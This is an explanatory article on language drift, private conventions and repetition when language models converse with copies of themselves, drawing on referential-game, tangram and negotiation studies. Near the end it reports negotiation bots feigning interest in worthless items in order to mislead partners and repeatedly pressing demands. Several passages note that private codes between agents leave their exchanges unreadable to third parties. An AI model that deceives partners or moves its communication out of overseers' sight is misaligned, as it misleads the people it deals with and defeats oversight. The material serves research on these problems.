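# Language drift and repetition in self-play dialogue

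## How self-play systems generate dialogue

In self-play dialogue, a language model converses with a copy of itself, or with a partner model that trains alongside it, and no human takes part. Researchers use these conversations to train models for tasks that require conversation, such as negotiation, to test chatbots cheaply, and to study how AI agents behave when they exchange messages for a long time without supervision. The text can deteriorate along the way. It may move away from how people use language, which the literature calls language drift, or it may become repetitive, with speakers repeating the same words or each new conversation closely resembling the last.

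Self-play comes from board games and poker. As Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) recount in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, programs such as AlphaGo surpassed human level by playing copies of themselves and training on the results. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, theory guarantees that self-play reaches optimal play, given enough model capacity and computing power. This guarantee does not hold when the task involves cooperating with people. The rules of a negotiation game don't fix what words mean, so two copies of a model can come to use them in ways no person would understand.

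An older field, emergent communication, studies agents that learn to communicate by playing games together, often with signals they invent. Its best-known exercise is the referential game, which *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. A sender sees a target picture and sends a message, which a receiver uses to pick the target out of a set. A language model has already been trained on English before it plays such a game, so it can lose some of that English as it plays.

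### One conversation, step by step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To write a reply, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker.

Suppose two copies of a model have to divide some books, hats and balls, as in the game that Liao and colleagues used. A program first gives each copy instructions that include the rules, the shared pool of objects, and what each type of object is worth to that player. One copy then writes an opening message, such as "I would like the books, and you can have the hats." The program pastes this message into the other copy's input, then pastes the reply into the first copy's input, and so on. Apart from the instructions, everything the copies read was written by a model.

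Chat models are trained on messages labeled as coming from a "user" or an "assistant", so the program has to keep two transcripts with opposite labels. In each copy's transcript, its own messages are labeled as the assistant's and its partner's as the user's. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) used this swap to let a model play the human in a casual chat, with a persona and a topic in its instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers usually don't train chat models to produce the user's messages. Without special instructions, two copies therefore both write as assistants, and ordinary chat training does not target that kind of conversation.

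The loop can also run without instructions or role labels. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected two models through plain text files. The first model received a seed sentence, the second received the first model's output, and the two alternated for 50 messages of at most 50 tokens each. This was not strictly self-play, because the models were different (Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B), but the feedback works the same way.

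Self-play conversations usually end after a fixed number of turns, where a turn is one message by one speaker. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) opened each debate with a neutral statement on a controversial topic and stopped it after 20 turns. A fixed count keeps two models talking after the point where two people would have said goodbye. In the negotiation game, a player ends the conversation by submitting a private proposal, and the partner must then submit one too. The game also stops after five invalid messages in a row, and neither player gets any points.

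The way the program draws each word also affects the dialogue. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours likely words. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely word. Maiti and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and drew only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to 95%, a common way to exclude very unlikely words. If the choice of words were fully deterministic, the same opening would always lead to the same conversation. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) avoids this by starting its conversations from different contexts.

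### Fixed weights and training

Some experiments use self-chat, in which the models talk but are not trained. Their weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, stay fixed, and only the input text changes from turn to turn. If the fifteenth message is strange, the cause is how the model responds to the previous fourteen, and the strangeness does not carry over to a new conversation. Chatbot developers took up self-chat because it is cheap. In *PLATO-2* (2020), one model played both partners in 200 ten-message conversations, and human judges rated a sample of 50. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* reports that ratings of self-chats agree well with ratings of chats with people for most systems, though not all.

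In self-play training, a model is trained on its own finished conversations. Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself per round. Each game produced two scored records, one from each player's side. They kept only the records that scored above the average and trained the model further on those. The new model then played the next 500 games, and the process repeated for up to ten rounds. Because this training changes the model's weights, a habit learned in one round carries over to the next, which can reinforce it.

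Both kinds of experiment usually start with a model trained on human text and, by default, add no more human text after that. In self-chat, no one asks for clarification when a speaker says something odd. Results from Liao and colleagues suggest how much this matters. Before any self-play training, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.7 points with its own copy and 4.6 with human partners in the cooperative version of the game, where both players receive the sum of their scores. Errors compounded between the copies, whereas people steered the model around its common mistakes, for instance by suggesting what to propose. In the version where each player kept only its own points, people had less reason to help, and the model averaged only 0.8 with humans and 0.4 with itself. The benefit of human partners therefore seems to come mostly from their willingness to correct the model.

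Training on a task score has the same gap. A deal reached in broken English earns as many points as a deal reached in good English. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes how speakers and listeners that learn at the same time adapt to each other and end up with habits specific to the pair. Human text comes back in only if a designer puts it there. One way, which Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) examine in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, is to keep training on human sentences while the model plays, and to minimise the sum

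task loss + α × imitation loss on human text,

where α sets how much the human text counts.

### How training changes the words

The imitation loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word in a human text. Suppose that after "I would like the" people write "books" half the time and "hats" half the time, while the model gives "books" a probability of 0.9 and "hats" 0.1. The loss is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303, or about 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that matched people exactly would have a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible here. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which in this example makes "hats" more likely.

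Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is effectively choosing between. In this example it is about 3.3, compared with 2 for the perfect model. Researchers also use a model trained on human text to score the messages from self-play. High perplexity then means that this model gives the words in those messages low probability.

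Reinforcement learning needs no human example. The model writes a message, something scores the outcome, and the policy gradient changes the weights θ in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(message | context),

where π is the probability that the model gave to its own message, ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that makes the message more likely, and A says how good the outcome was compared with a baseline, such as the average of other attempts. If A is positive the message becomes more likely, and if A is negative it becomes less likely. In the simpler algorithms, as Lambert points out, every word in a reply gets the same A. A clumsy phrase in a successful negotiation is then reinforced along with the offer that closed the deal.

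Liao and colleagues used a filter that lies between the two methods. It minimises cross-entropy, but on the model's own writing, and gives above-average games a weight of one and all others a weight of zero.

Some self-play systems score the outcome by comparing the generated text with a reference text. Lu and colleagues did this with BLEU in a translation game where one model turns French into English and a second turns that English into German. For each sequence length, usually one to four words, BLEU takes the share of the candidate text's word sequences that appear in the reference, counting a repeated sequence at most as many times as it occurs there. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference. For example, if the candidate is "I want the red hat" and the reference is "I want the blue hat", four of the five words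 and two of the four word pairs match, so BLEU with sequences of up to two words is √(0.8 × 0.5), about 0.63. Lu and colleagues used BLEU on the German to measure success at the task, and BLEU on the English to check whether the intermediate message was still a decent translation. When they trained the models on the task alone, the German score rose while the English score collapsed.

### KL divergence

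Most formal work on drift needs a distance between two probability distributions, and it nearly always uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

KL divergence averages the log-ratio of P's probability to Q's over text drawn from P, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. Swapping P and Q can change its value, so it is not a true distance. Below, KL "from P to Q" means KL(P‖Q).

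Take the books and hats again, with (0.5, 0.5) for people and (0.9, 0.1) for the model.

- From model to human: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.
- From human to model: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats.

The KL divergence from human to model is the gap between the model's cross-entropy, 1.20, and the lowest possible value, 0.69. Imitation training on human text minimises cross-entropy, and because the lowest possible value is fixed, it also minimises this divergence.

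Roughly speaking, KL from model to human penalizes the model for saying what people would not say, while KL from human to model penalizes it for no longer saying what they would. If the model gives "hats" a probability of only 0.001 and the other word 0.999, KL from human to model jumps to about 2.76, and it grows without limit as the probability of "hats" approaches zero. KL from model to human rises only to about 0.69 and can go no higher in this example. If the model instead keeps both words equally likely but gives a tenth of its probability to an invented word that people use one time in a million, KL from model to human is about 1.06 and KL from human to model is only 0.11.

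Training penalties usually use the first direction, from the model to a reference model, a frozen copy that stands in for human usage. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(model‖reference),

and they list language drift among the problems the penalty is meant to limit. The direction is convenient, since the average runs over text that the model is writing during training anyway. An exact value would need a sum over every possible text, so programs estimate it from samples. The penalty is optional, though. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes omit it, and Lambert observes that many developers of reasoning models have switched it off entirely.

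Some definitions of drift measure KL divergence in the opposite direction from the training penalty. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, averaged over prompts. They treat the human distribution, which no one can compute, as fixed but unknown. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) makes drift measurable by substituting the original pretrained model for human language and comparing next-word probabilities on ordinary text. A model can therefore have a low penalty during training and a high drift score afterwards without either measurement being wrong.

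All of these numbers come from comparing a model's output with human usage or a stand-in for it. That is the right comparison for language drift, which can affect grammar, the meaning of words, or how a partner interprets them. Detecting repetition requires a comparison with earlier text in the same conversation, and repetition that sustains itself over several turns becomes a loop. Loss of variety is visible only across many conversations, because each one may be in good English. The lines below are invented.

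| Failure | Compare the message with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language drift | Human usage | "Book me two is, hat you yes." |
| Repetition | Earlier text in the same conversation | "Great, so we agree! Great, so we agree!" |
| Loss of variety | The model's other conversations | "I'd like the books, and you can have the rest." (its opening in every game, whatever the books are worth) |

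## Three kinds of language drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, by Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, distinguishes three ways a message can drift from human usage and proposes a way to measure each. In structural drift, the message is bad English. In semantic drift, it is good English that doesn't fit the facts. In pragmatic drift, it is fluent and true, but the model's partner has learned to read it in a way no person would. Lee and colleagues had already separated structural from semantic drift in a translation game, so the new category was pragmatic drift.

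Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. The log probability that a language model trained on human text gives to a message m, written log p(m), measures this drift. The model has no input about what the message describes, so it scores only the English.

Semantic drift is a loss of literal accuracy, where the words no longer fit the thing they describe. It is measured by log p(m|i), the log probability of the message m given the image i, under an image-captioning model. "A dog is asleep" and "a cat is asleep" should get a similar log p(m), the log probability of the message without the image. If the image shows a dog, the sentence about the cat should get a much lower log p(m|i).

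Pragmatic drift is a divergence between the interpretation the speaker relies on and the one a person would give. It is the hardest kind to detect automatically, because it depends on the task and on how an actual person reads the message. The measure is a difference between two success rates:

Δ = success with the listener trained alongside the speaker − success with human listeners.

A positive Δ suggests that the trained listener gets something from the messages that people do not.

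### The picture game

The experiment behind these definitions was a referential game with two pictures. Both players saw both pictures, but only the speaker knew which one was the target. Each player received a reward of 1 if the listener chose the target and -1 if it didn't. Guessing would succeed half the time.

The pictures came from Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 synthetic images, many of them showing two children called Mike and Jenny. Each has about six captions written by people. The researchers made two test sets of 1,000 pairs each, an easy one and a difficult one in which the paired pictures look alike. They first checked whether the human captions were good enough for the game. People given a random caption of the target found the right picture in 81% of difficult pairs, and in 97% when another person had looked at both pictures and chosen the caption that best distinguished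 the target.

Lazaridou and colleagues then compared speakers that had learned in different ways:

- The reward-only speaker started with no language. It had 100 meaningless symbols and learned from the game's reward how to use them.
- The captioning speaker imitated human captions and never played. It ignored the second picture.
- The finetuned speaker began as the captioner, and the reward then changed the same weights, with or without a KL penalty for moving away from the original captioner.
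- The multi-task speaker learned from captions and from the reward at the same time. The captions had a weight of either 0.1 or 1.
- The reranking speaker left the captioner's weights unchanged. The captioner wrote 20 candidate sentences, and a separate small network learned from the reward which one to send.

The study had two versions of reranking. One, the product of experts, multiplied a learned score for how well a sentence suited this pair of pictures by the captioner's own probability for the sentence, raised to a power λ. With λ = 0, the captioner's probability stopped mattering once it had written the candidates. The other version, the noisy channel, chose sentences in proportion to

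p(target | sentence, both pictures) × p(sentence | target).

The left-hand factor is the speaker's own estimate of how a listener would react, so this speaker learned to predict its listener.

The researchers collected 400 human judgments per speaker. Each session mixed messages from several similar speakers so that nobody could get used to one speaker's habits. The human score therefore measures how well a stranger understands the messages, while the trained listener had worked with the same speaker throughout training.

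These networks were small, even compared with the chat models of a few years later. The speaker wrote with a single-layer LSTM, a recurrent design that transformers have since replaced in most language models, and had an English vocabulary of 2,685 words. The study shows that each kind of drift can happen, but its results can't be used to predict how far a current model would drift.

### What drifted

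These are the results on the difficult pairs. The log probabilities are averages, and lower values mean more drift.

| Speaker | log p(m) | log p(m\|i) | Success with own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | – | – | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Captioning, most likely words | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Finetuned, no KL penalty | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Finetuned, with KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
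| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | −10.18 | −8.79 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | −8.95 | −7.94 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The reward-only speaker did best with its own listener and worst with people, who did no better than chance. It started with no English, so it is the extreme case.

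The finetuned speaker started with English but lost it without the KL penalty. For one picture it wrote "it is camping camping [...] camping". A message's log probability is the sum over its words, so longer messages get lower scores, but length doesn't explain a score of −442. Even spread over 25 words, the length of the longest human caption, that is almost −18 per word, compared with about −1.7 for a five-word caption that totals −8.63.

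With the KL penalty, log p(m) recovered to −11.75 and the speaker wrote proper sentences again, but people still understood it less well than the captioner that had never played the game (0.69 against 0.78). Raising the multi-task speaker's caption weight from 0.1 to 1 also made it more fluent, improving log p(m) from −18.08 to −10.68, but people understood it no better.

The measures can also disagree. Excluding common function words, 78% of the words from the multi-task speaker with the low caption weight also appeared in human captions of the picture, slightly more than for the plain captioner. But only 18% of the multi-task speaker's three-word sequences appeared in those captions. It often used the right words but arranged them wrongly, as in "mike is jenny on the the tent".

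Semantic drift was subtler. The product of experts sometimes used "tree" to mean the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree", yet its average log p(m|i) was only about one unit below the captioner's. Rerankers have an advantage on this measure because their sentences come from a captioning model, and an average over a test set can hide a few words whose meanings have changed. Log p(m|i) also falls when the grammar collapses, so a low value is not clear evidence of semantic drift either.

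The rerankers did best with people overall. The noisy channel reached 0.86, a statistically significant improvement over the captioner. The reward could not alter the model that produced its sentences, so the game only affected which sentence it sent. But the reranker can't send a sentence that the captioner never proposes. Lazaridou and colleagues expected the method to work poorly with a more general language model, because there might be no sample that suited the situation.

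### Choosing among true sentences

The product of experts had a gap of about 0.1 between its own listener and people, although its grammar was nearly intact. False captions could have caused some of this gap, so the researchers replaced the captioner's candidates with up to five human captions of the target picture. The speaker could then send only fluent, true sentences, and the reward could only influence which one it chose.

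They then let the reward change more and more of the system. When only the reranker learned from it, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%, so Δ was −0.04. When the speaker's image network also learned, Δ rose to +0.02 (92% for the listener and 90% for people). When both players' image networks learned, Δ reached +0.08 (96% and 88%).

In one test game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". This was true of both pictures, so a person could only have guessed, yet the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had taken on a private meaning between speaker and listener. It may have meant that Mike has a yellow hat, or that the target was the darker picture, but they did not establish which.

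A speaker that only chooses among existing captions can still develop a code, because its choice carries information. With five true captions available, it can signal up to five different things, and the listener only needs to tell two pictures apart. Suppose the speaker happens to choose captions that mention hats slightly more often when the target is the darker picture. A listener that learns from the results can pick up on this, and its correct choices then reward the speaker, which strengthens the habit. Both players need to see brightness in a similar way for this to work, which may be why the gap was widest when both image networks were learning.

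The evidence for harm to human understanding is weaker than the gap suggests. The trained listener's improvement accounts for 0.08 of the total change of 0.12, and the decline among people for only 0.04. The paper calls this decline significant, but if each rate is based on 400 judgments, as in the main experiment, the drop from 0.92 to 0.88 is slightly less than two standard errors.

A speaker that hasn't drifted can also have a Δ other than zero. The study included a speaker that learned nothing and always sent the caption sharing the fewest words with the other picture's captions. Its Δ was −0.14, because people understood the captions better than the small listener network did. A speaker could therefore drift noticeably and still have a negative Δ. It is more informative to look at how Δ changes during training, or to compare it with the Δ of an untrained speaker that plays the same game.

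One response is to stop the listener from adapting. The researchers trained a listener on well-chosen human captions, froze it, and used it to reward four of the speakers. Success with human listeners rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for the finetuned speaker with the KL penalty and from 0.81 to 0.86 for the product of experts with λ = 0. It hardly changed for the noisy channel (0.86 to 0.87) and fell for the multi-task speaker with the low caption weight (0.71 to 0.68). The product of experts still scored higher with the frozen listener (0.93) than with humans (0.86), so a speaker can still learn the quirks of a listener that never changes.

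### Jargon, mixed languages and private shorthand

All three measures compare a model with human usage, which varies from person to person. Log p(m) measures how unusual a message is, and an unusual message can still be clear. Suppose a negotiating model writes "2 bks 4 me, u take hats". A reference model trained on newspapers would give this a very low log p(m), though most people would understand it at once and nothing in it is false.

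Jargon raises the same problem. Sullivan and Koller allow the human reference to depend on the task, so that mathematical reasoning can be compared with how people write mathematics. By that standard, a trade's technical terms are not drift when the model is doing that trade's work. Their example of "Claudish", the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude models, is harder to classify. Users have built translators for this style, in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. Programmers use "merge", "gated" and "land" in this way, but few would put them together like that. Whether this phrasing counts as structural drift depends on which people the reference model learned from.

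It is just as uncertain whether mixing languages counts as drift. Some models switch between English and Chinese while reasoning. Sullivan and Koller doubt that this is true drift, since bilingual people also switch languages. Switching may even help. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that unrestricted reasoning was significantly more accurate on a set of maths problems than reasoning restricted to one language. A reference model trained only on English would penalise every Chinese word, while one trained on bilingual conversations might not. In a dialogue, it is more useful to ask whether the partner reads both languages.

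Human languages also change constantly. Brandizzi cites the linguist Edward Sapir, who saw drift as cumulative movement in a particular direction. But according to *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021), the meanings of human words change much more slowly than the tasks we use them for. Large populations and frequent use help words survive. In self-play, the population is only two models, and they often have only one task.

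Jacob and colleagues also use "semantic drift" more broadly, for any use of a message that is inconsistent with its natural meaning. In their simplest game, an instructor tells an executor which of two buttons to press. The pair gets full marks if "push red" leads to the red button, but also if both players take it to mean "push blue". The fault lies in their shared interpretation rather than in a false caption, so it resembles pragmatic drift under the threefold division. In their larger experiment, the instructor could only choose from 500 well-formed human instructions, which ruled out structural drift. Studies that report "semantic drift" may therefore be measuring different things.

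People also form private codes. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) gave two students, separated by a screen, identical sets of twelve cards, each showing a tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes. One student described the figures so that the other could put the cards in the right order. In their account, the speaker proposes a phrase, and the partner accepts it, corrects it or asks for more, until both believe they have understood each other, and the two try to minimise their combined effort. Over repeated rounds, a description such as "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" shrinks to "the dinosaur".

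An overhearer who can't ask questions understands such talk less well, and people can exploit this. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) note that the theory also holds for partners who try to hide what they are referring to from overhearers. Yet outsiders can often understand human shorthand. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, found that people who hadn't taken part could interpret the conventions from such games, and so could models that process both text and images. They note that outsiders may not understand teenage slang such as "rizz" but can generally understand regional words such as "roundabout".

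### Conventions between large models

Large models did not at first develop conventions on their own. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) found that all the multimodal models it tested struggled to introduce them as speakers. More recent work with GPT-5 has produced conflicting results.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ten tangrams to each other over 50 rounds. The partners alternated roles and received feedback after each round. Each tangram came up once in every block of ten rounds.

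| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy later | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% (block 5) | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% (block 4) | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% (block 5) | about 30 by the end |

The two copies began about as badly as the mixed pairs and ended almost 30 points ahead of them, with no change to the weights. Style seems to explain only part of the gap. People mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 described geometry. When the researchers told GPT-5 to use short analogies, its messages became as short as human ones and the mixed pairs improved somewhat, but their accuracy remained well below that of human pairs. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form conventions is a property of the pair, and that partners need similar ways of interpreting what they see.

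This looks like the gap that defines pragmatic drift, but Lazaridou and colleagues gave the same speaker's messages to both kinds of listener, whereas here each kind of pair had its own conversations. Measuring pragmatic drift directly would require showing people the late messages between two copies of GPT-5 and seeing whether they pick the right figures.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GPT-5 pairs form pacts, which are temporary agreements within one pair, as distinct from conventions, which a whole community shares. (Many other studies call both conventions.) The study matched rounds from different pairs describing the same tangram at a similar point in the game. This created artificial partners who had experience of the figure but not of each other. If pairs form pacts, real partners should share more vocabulary than artificial ones.

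Human partners shared vocabulary with their real partners far more than with artificial ones. Copies of GPT-5 shared vocabulary with real partners in 97.9% of turns and with artificial ones in 98.2%. The models succeeded in 95% of rounds by writing long descriptions, using about 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for people. By the end of a session, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the models still used about 90%.

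These results are compatible. Jones and colleagues had no artificial pairs, so their GPT-5 pairs may all have settled on similar descriptions. These would form a dialect of the model that any two copies could use without a previous conversation. The settings also differed. Wang and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at length before each message, and it was accurate from the beginning, so its pairs had little need to agree on descriptions. Their sessions also ended early if a model leaked the answer, which left fewer chances to shorten a description.

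Training can teach a model to shorten its descriptions as a game goes on. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in simulated games with a model as listener. At each turn the speaker wrote four descriptions, and training favoured the shortest one that the listener understood over any that were longer or failed. In later games with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over the course of a game, while success rose by about 15%. People also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained for success alone.

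The speaker needed to be trained for both success and brevity. Training for success alone made messages 7% longer over a game, and training for brevity alone reduced accuracy with a simulated listener to near chance. The listener's design probably mattered too. It had learned from human captions and stayed fixed while the speaker trained, so the two could not develop a code together. The researchers also shuffled the pictures before each guess, which stopped the listener from relying on the labels of earlier answers.

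### When a convention is a failure

There is a good case for leaving private conventions alone. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, point out that people design what they say for particular listeners and don't expect everyone to understand it. If two software agents only ever talk to each other, plain English may be inefficient. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) deliberately has agents invent compact systems of symbols, with rules for using them, and favours the systems that give correct answers in few tokens. A measure that treats every departure from English as damage would give such a system a poor score even when it works as intended.

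The case against drift starts from the same principle. Lazaridou and colleagues wanted a speaker that could talk to people, and used a trained listener as a stand-in for a person. A code that only this listener understands defeats that purpose, however well it works in the game. Even when agents talk only to each other, someone may need to check what they agreed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which agents gain bandwidth by abandoning human language, but third parties can no longer read the exchange.

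Efficiency also doesn't justify every kind of drift. Unlike human shorthand, a long run of "camping" saves no words, and "Mike has a hat" is only one word shorter than "Mike has a yellow hat", which might have told a person which picture to choose. The game didn't penalise longer messages, so the pair had no reason to be brief. The speaker from Vaduguru and colleagues shows that a model can become much briefer and easier for people to understand at the same time, at least in a game with four pictures.

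Conventions also differ in how easily a newcomer can notice and interpret them. "The dinosaur" is shortened from a longer description, so an outsider can often work out what it refers to or ask. An invented symbol is harder to interpret, but it at least looks unfamiliar. A person who reads "Mike has a hat" understands every word and has no reason to suspect that it means anything else. Lazaridou and colleagues considered pragmatic drift the most severe of the three kinds, and neither log p(m) nor log p(m|i) can reveal it when the sentence is fluent and true.

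## Why rewarding task success changes the language

A task reward depends on what a conversation achieves, and two players can achieve the same result using words in many different ways. The two-button game of Jacob and colleagues illustrates the consequences.

### A game with two words

The speaker sees which button is right and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The listener then presses a button. Each button is right half the time, and the pair earns 1 point for the right button and nothing for the wrong one.

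Let p be the probability that the speaker sends the message a person would send, and q the probability that the listener presses the button that the message names. The pair succeeds if both players follow English or if both reverse it, so the average reward is

R = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

R is 1 if both players always follow English (p = q = 1) or both always reverse it (p = q = 0, the swapped code). R is 0 if one always follows English and the other always reverses it. The reward therefore doesn't penalise the players for departing from English as long as they agree with each other.

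Training moves p and q in the direction that raises R, at a speed set by the gradients:

dR/dp = 2q − 1 and dR/dq = 2p − 1.

The speaker moves toward English if the listener follows English more than half the time, and away from it otherwise. Likewise, the listener moves toward English only if the speaker uses English more than half the time.

If both players learn at the same rate, the outcome depends on the sum of p and q. Adding the gradients gives 2(p + q − 1), so a sum above 1 grows until both players follow English, and a sum below 1 shrinks until both reverse it. Jacob and colleagues prove that a pair starting below 1 ends in the swapped code, even if the listener initially favored English. For example, if q = 0.6 and p = 0.3, the speaker's gradient is +0.2 and the listener's is −0.4, so q falls faster than p rises. p reaches about 0.33 before q drops below one half, and then both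 fall toward zero.

Freezing the listener changes the outcome. With q fixed at 0.9, the speaker's gradient is always +0.8, so even a speaker that starts at p = 0.05 ends up at p = 1, where it earns 0.9. If the listener were also learning, the same pair would end up in the swapped code, because 0.05 + 0.9 is less than 1. But the result depends on how well the frozen listener reads English. A listener fixed at q = 0.4 would push the speaker toward the wrong word.

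Two models that already know English would start with p and q close to 1, and this game would make them follow English more strictly. Drift therefore has to start where this pressure is weaker, and one candidate is a word that the listener ignores. If the listener presses a button at random whatever the message, q is 0.5 and the speaker's gradient is zero. Ordinary sentences contain many words that a listener can ignore. In "please push the red button", a listener that reacts only to "red" will do equally well if "please" changes to "camping".

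A word's use can drift even when its expected gradient is zero. Training estimates the gradient from a limited number of games, and it reinforces every word of a successful message, including those that made no difference. The resulting changes to a word's probability cancel out on average but not in any single run. The word also shares weights with words that do matter, so its probability can shift when those weights change. The reward does not correct these shifts, which may be how "punk" came to stand for "child" in the translation game of Lee and colleagues.

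The number of possible codes grows with the number of words. Ten messages can stand for ten buttons in 3,628,800 ways, all of which earn the full reward, but only one matches English. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) examined whether a task might favour one code, and reports that no two of its ten training runs settled on the same mapping from signals to meanings, although communication raised success at the joint task from 0.325 to 0.900. Agents that start with a language can also drift without losing reward. In a toy game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), the listener sometimes recovered the right object from the wrong message.

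### Bots that haggle

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech encountered this problem when they trained bots to negotiate over books, hats and balls (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). They first paid crowd workers to play the game with each other, which produced 5,808 dialogues. Each player had private values for the items, which totaled 10 points for the whole pool, and both players scored zero if they entered conflicting splits at the end. People reached a deal in 80% of the dialogues and scored 6.0 points on average.

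A small recurrent network then learned to imitate these dialogues. It wrote fluent English but negotiated poorly. Lewis's slides about the study, *Deal of No Deal?*, illustrate this with a bot that replies "Sounds good to me!" to "I'll take everything."

The researchers next had the network practise against a copy of itself, with its points as the reward. Each word that the learner wrote got the weight

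0.95^k × (score − average score so far),

where k is the number of tokens between that word and the end of the dialogue. Suppose a deal earns 8 points when the average is 6. A word at the very end gets a weight of 2, and a word 20 tokens earlier gets about 0.7.

When both copies learned this way, their messages moved away from human language, so Lewis and colleagues froze the partner and trained only one copy. They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. In the two-word game, freezing the partner keeps q fixed, while the supervised update pushes the learning copy toward English, even on words the partner ignores. Lewis and colleagues give no figures for the runs in which both copies learned, so it is impossible to tell how much each remedy contributed.

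The researchers also tried planning. Before sending a message, the bot generated ten candidate messages, simulated five possible endings of the conversation for each, and sent the one with the highest expected score. Planning doesn't change the weights, so they could add it to either the imitation network or the one trained on reward. The scores below count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Bot | Perplexity on human messages | Score against the imitation bot | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
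|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.47 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reward | 5.86 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and planning | – | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reward and planning | – | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The rise in perplexity from 5.47 to 5.86 means the reward-trained bot assigned about 7% less probability, on average, to the words in people's messages. The KL divergence from human to model therefore rose by ln(5.86/5.47), or about 0.07 nats per word. This increase is small, and it doesn't necessarily mean the bot's English got worse. Lewis and colleagues point out that the bot may have made different decisions about what to say. For example, some of their bots feigned interest in an object that was worthless to them so that they could "concede" it later. People did this less often, but it can be done in perfectly good English.

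Another of their measures supports this caution. They ranked 2,083 human messages by how strongly each bot favoured them, and noted the position of the message a person had actually sent. Its average position was 522 for the imitation bot and 518 for the reward-trained bot, which was therefore slightly closer to people. Adding planning to the imitation bot worsened the average to 844, even though planning didn't change the bot's weights.

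### A frozen partner has weaknesses too

Reward training raised the bot's score by 1.7 points against the imitation bot, the kind of partner it had practised with. Against people, its average score fell by 0.4 points because more negotiations failed. Its human partners' average fell by 0.8 points, so the bot's deficit against them shrank from 1.1 points to 0.7.

Part of the problem was that bots trained on reward or using planning tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation bot than on people. If a partner accepts a demand with a probability of 30% each time, however often it has heard it, at least one of four attempts will succeed 76% of the time. People get annoyed instead, and in these negotiations they often preferred to walk away with nothing. In one conversation on Lewis's slides, the bot sends "I will take the balls and hat" four times, and its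 human partner asks whether it is reading the messages.

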